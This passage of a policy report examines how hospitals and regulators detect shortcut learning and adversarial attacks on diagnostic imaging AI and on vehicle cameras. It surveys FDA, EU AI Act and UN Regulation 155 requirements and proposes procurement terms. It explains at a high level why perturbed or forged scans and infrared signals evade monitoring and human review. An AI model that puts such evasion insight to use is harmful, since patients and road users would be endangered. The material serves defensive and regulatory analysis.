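A jump in the program's output after a scanner update suggests that the program relies on something the update changed, but it could also mean that the scanner began receiving sicker patients that week. The hospital can check whether the mix of ages, referrals and confirmed diagnoses has changed. A better test, if the manufacturer can do it, is to process the same raw exposures with the old and new software. Each pair of images then shows the same patient at the same moment, so any consistent difference in the program's output must come from the processing.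 An equipment change can therefore help the hospital detect a shortcut that it could not see while the scanner stayed the same.

A threshold set on one manufacturer's mammograms can miss cancers on another's, so a drop in alarms can be a worse sign than a rise. Staff might welcome the drop, and to notice the missed cancers, a hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, including for patients the program cleared. If 5% of patients have the disease, it takes about 2,000 images to collect 100 ill patients, or four weeks on one of the machines in the example. With 100 ill patients, a drop in detection from 80% to 70% is 2.5 times the standard error. Collecting enough confirmed diagnoses takes much longer for a cancer that takes years to appear.

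Small hospitals may never collect enough cases on their own. The ICE Community reports that the ACR approved a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, developed with SIIM, and has described the technical framework of Assess-AI, a registry that helps hospitals monitor their AI programs. If many hospitals contribute data, such a registry could show whether scores shift wherever a particular software version is installed.

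Monitoring cannot detect a shortcut whose effect never changes. If a program has given patients scanned on the portable machine scores that are too high since its first day, the weekly figures will look stable, and only a comparison between machines or a full audit will reveal the problem. Monitoring is also nearly useless against a targeted attack, because one altered image in 100,000 does not noticeably change any average.

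### When the doctor can still see the disease

A small perturbation leaves the disease visible, so a radiologist who reads the scan independently can reach the right diagnosis even without noticing the tampering. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, clinicians read most of the altered X-rays the same way as the originals.

Human review gives much less protection against a forged scan, where the disease itself is false or missing. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists in the experiment diagnosed real and AI-generated X-rays with about 92% accuracy on both. A convincing fake fracture would therefore have led them to diagnose a fracture. RSNA lists some visual clues to fakes, such as overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines, but these come from wholly artificial images and may be absent when a forger changes only a small part of a real scan.

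Even when the disease is visible, a doctor may accept the software's wrong answer. This tendency to trust an automated result over one's own judgement is called automation bias. Its effect on safety can be written as

share of disease missed = d + (1 − d) × m,

where m is the share that the doctor would miss alone, and d is how often the doctor simply accepts a wrong "healthy" result. A doctor who misses 10% alone and never defers to the software still misses 10% when an attacker has fooled it. If the same doctor defers 30% of the time, the share rises to 37%.

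The value of d under attack is uncertain. The reader studies by Zhou, Pal, Tordjman and their colleagues tested whether doctors could recognise fakes or still make the diagnosis. They did not measure how often doctors abandon a correct reading because the software gives a different answer, so their results may overstate how well human review works in a hospital that displays the software's answer from the start.

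A hospital can reduce the risk by having doctors record their own reading before they see the software's result. The breast cancer program Allix5 already has a similar rule. But the software then saves little reading time, and the hospital may have bought it to save time.

This order also produces a record of every disagreement between doctor and software. Most disagreements will be ordinary mistakes by one or the other, so a single case is weak evidence of tampering. A cluster from one outside clinic or one scanner is a better reason to investigate.

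Doctors can't read scans before the software does if it decides which scans they read, or in what order. If it wrongly places a scan low in the queue, a doctor will eventually see the disease, but perhaps too late for a patient with a collapsed lung. If it clears scans without any human reading, nobody may see the disease. The hospital could have doctors read a random 5% of the cleared scans, which would reveal a fault affecting hundreds of patients, but a single altered scan would still have a 95% chance of going unread.

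## What medical device, AI and vehicle rules require

Only the maker of a closed diagnostic program can run the strongest tests on it, so what a hospital knows about the program depends partly on what the law requires the maker to test and publish. As of December 2026, US rules required makers of several types of imaging software to report how it performs on different equipment. The European law that names adversarial examples will not apply to medical device makers until August 2028. No binding rule in either place specifies a test with small perturbations.

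### Binding US rules for imaging software

The FDA puts most diagnostic imaging software in its middle risk class, where makers must meet "special controls", binding requirements written for one type of device. The controls for software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous date from January 2020. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the test images to include enough cases from important subsets, including those "defined by image acquisition characteristics", to estimate performance and its margin of error in each. The labelling, including the user manual, must summarise the results by relevant confounders such as imaging equipment.

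Almost the same test-set rule, reproduced on GovInfo, applies to software that prioritizes scans for radiologists to read. On 17 June 2026 the FDA added the rule to the regulations for software that measures structures in scans (eCFR, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*). Makers of this measurement software must also give users a version history and explain how they will announce changes, which helps hospitals that monitor results by version.

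A maker can meet these rules without knowing which features its model uses. The rules leave the choice of accuracy measure open. In the invented pneumonia audit, a maker that reported only the AUC for each machine would have hidden the excess false alarms. The rules also don't define "enough". If a program detects 80% of cases in a subset with 50 ill patients, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and with 200 ill patients it is still about 5.5.

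The FDA sets special controls separately for each device type. On 30 November 2026 it issued final orders for two more types, one of which analyses images from a camera that the patient swallows, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The FDA had first applied the classification for that type in December 2023, so the published regulations can lag years behind its decisions.

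A separate statute, Section 524B of the US device law, covers security. Congress enacted it in December 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). It applies broadly to devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The maker must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security and must list the device's software components. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA cybersecurity premarket submission deficiencies* notes that failure to comply is a prohibited act. The statute does not name adversarial perturbations, but its general wording could cover them.

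### What the FDA only recommends

FDA guidance binds manufacturers only where it cites a law or regulation. FDA issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) on 3 February, replacing a version from June 2025. The guidance argues that a sporadic software fault may be an acceptable risk in normal use, but that an attacker who finds it might trigger it continuously. The same reasoning applies to non-robust features, because a classifier that misreads one unusual scan in 10,000 may be safe enough until someone can produce that error at will.

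In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published on 7 January 2025, the FDA lists "model evasion", its term for deceiving a model with crafted or modified inputs, among the threats that makers should consider. It asks for security tests including fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed input, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither necessarily includes a search for small perturbations, because a perturbed scan is a well-formed file. The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict input checks as defences, and asks makers to explain how they handled any resulting loss of accuracy.

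The draft also warns about shortcuts, especially when different groups of patients come from different sites. The FDA therefore recommends that test data come from sites that did not supply development data, and suggests using at least three geographically diverse US sites. It also recommends that manufacturers break down the results by site and equipment, including camera brand, and include this analysis in the labelling. However, a subgroup needs to be large enough for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

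The draft recommends monitoring plans that track changes in patients and in input data. The FDA generally does not require such a plan for a device allowed on the market as equivalent to an existing device, but it may require one for a new type of device, such as Allix5, or for a device in the highest risk class.

None of this was final by late 2026. The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as guidance to publish "as resources permit". That fiscal year ended on 30 September, and on 22 October the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described the document as a draft.

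### The EU AI Act and medical devices

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not specify a perturbation bound, an attack method or an acceptable error rate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker tested and that users can expect.

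These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the start date is now 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for easing the burden on makers.

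Once the duties apply, a maker will have to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The Act treats a medical AI system as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment and the system is either the device itself or a safety component of it. The Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to exclude functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. This may exempt software that speeds up a scanner's workflow, but it should not affect a diagnostic program sold as a device in its own right.

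The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission could therefore lift parts of Article 15 for some medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, but it does not mention adversarial examples.

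The Omnibus lets outside assessors approved under the medical device rules assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after it took effect. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so assessors will need approval under the AI Act itself to continue.

### Vehicle rules and invisible signals

Article 15 of the AI Act does not directly bind car makers, because the Act leaves EU vehicle approval laws mostly outside its scope. The European Parliament and Council say that these laws will include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but give no date.

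Car makers in the EU must follow UN Regulation 155, an international rule on vehicle cybersecurity that has covered all new vehicles there since July 2024. The maker must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test its security measures before an authority approves the vehicle. The regulation's examples of threats include manipulating what a sensor records, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. An infrared pattern on a stop sign is similar, because it deceives the camera without breaking into the car's computers. But the regulation does not prescribe a test with infrared light or flicker, so whether a maker runs one depends on its risk assessment and on what the authority will accept. The United States does not apply this regulation, and makers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

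In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety risks from AI errors in road vehicles. It guides manufacturers in building a documented case, with evidence, that those risks are acceptably low. It too appears to leave the choice of test signals to the manufacturer.

Invisible signals could easily be missed under both documents. A security team may consider a roadside lamp outside its remit because nobody has attacked the car's electronics, while a safety team may consider deliberate deception a security problem. A manufacturer can avoid this by giving one team responsibility for everything that can alter the camera's picture, including light that drivers cannot see.

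### The rules compared on three questions

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Must the maker test small perturbations? | Must it test across sites or equipment? | Must it give buyers the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US special controls for cancer-lesion software | Binding | Not specified | Equipment, yes; sites only if they count as a relevant confounder | Yes, a summary |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft | No, but it names evasion and suggests defences | Recommends both | Recommends it |
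| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Law, but not applicable until 2 August 2028 | Needs suitable measures, with no set test | Data must suit the setting of use, with no set test | Yes, levels of accuracy, robustness and security |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU | Only if the maker's risk assessment calls for it | Not specified | No, the approval authority sees the evidence |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Left to the maker | Left to the maker | No duty |

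For now, US law is stricter than EU law on differences between scanners, while EU law will be more explicit about attacks. Neither requires an unlinked test set or a test for shortcuts. A maker could therefore report good results on every scanner for a model that relies on a shortcut that appears in images from all of them, such as a chest drain.

### What makers and hospitals each have to do

Nearly all of these duties fall on manufacturers. The FDA calls cybersecurity a responsibility that manufacturers share with healthcare facilities, but its guidance creates no legal duty for hospitals. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to their devices, and US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These reports will rarely expose a shortcut or a perturbed scan, because a tumour missed for either reason looks like an ordinary software error.

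From August 2028, EU hospitals that use high-risk medical AI will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell the maker about risks. Where they control the input data, they will also have to ensure that it suits the system's purpose. A hospital that connects a scanner missing from the maker's list of compatible equipment could therefore be in breach. None of these duties requires a robustness test.

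The Omnibus makes it easier to audit AI systems for bias. Data on ethnicity and health have special protection in EU law, and the AI Act originally gave only makers of high-risk systems explicit permission to use such data to detect bias. The European Parliament and Council have extended this permission to organisations that use the systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the processing must be strictly necessary and is allowed only when anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. A hospital could rely on this to compare a program's error rates between ethnic groups.

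### What a buyer can ask for by contract

Where the rules are silent, a hospital can make disclosure a condition of purchase. The following terms would address the main gaps:

- detection and false-alarm rates at the product's actual threshold, for each scanner model the hospital owns, with the number of patients behind each figure
- the results of an attack that uses the model's parameters, with the perturbation bound, the number of steps and the accuracy before and after
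- a shortcut test for any attribute that the hospital's own audit finds suspicious
- the name of any public model on which the product builds, since shared pre-training can make attacks transfer more easily
- notice before each update, and a period in which the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same images
- permission to test the product on altered images and to share the findings with other hospitals

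If a maker objects that the details of an attack would help criminals, a confidentiality clause can cover those details and still allow the error rates to be disclosed. Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but a regional purchasing group could include them in a joint tender.

A company buying a fleet of cars could ask whether the camera that reads signs has an infrared filter and a global shutter, and whether the maker has tested it with infrared and flickering light. Private buyers can hardly negotiate over these features or tests, so the approval rules matter more for them.

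### Should the law prescribe the tests?

A related US dispute concerned how much to leave to makers' own judgement. In October 2025 a radiology AI company, Harrison.ai, asked the FDA to exempt some diagnostic and triage software from review before sale. Under the proposal, described in AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, makers would have assessed the risk of each device themselves and chosen a monitoring plan to match. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai says it wanted to give doctors more comprehensive diagnostic support without reducing safeguards. The FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's reasons as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

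The argument for requiring specific tests is that makers who choose their own can choose easy ones. The maker of a program like Hasan and colleagues' malaria classifier could truthfully report that it resists single-step attacks and omit the multi-step attacks that defeat it. A common test would also let hospitals compare products. Failures in radiology AI may be silent, as RSNA argued when opposing the petition, so a hospital cannot count on noticing a weakness while using the product.

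The argument for letting manufacturers choose their own methods is that a fixed test quickly becomes outdated and encourages them to optimize for that test. A model may withstand the attack used in the test and still fail against a different one. A required pass mark could also harm patients, because manufacturers might meet it through adversarial training that reduces accuracy on ordinary scans.

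These objections apply mainly to setting a pass mark, and much less to requiring makers to report results. A reasonable rule would require every maker to run a standard attack and publish the result, along with error rates for each scanner, but leave the maker to decide how to improve them. The details belong in technical standards rather than legislation, because experts can revise standards as attacks improve. The European Commission could ask for this in the standards that makers are still waiting for. Without a duty to report, a maker can keep its model's parameters and weaknesses secret, and hospitals can't run the strongest test themselves without the parameters.
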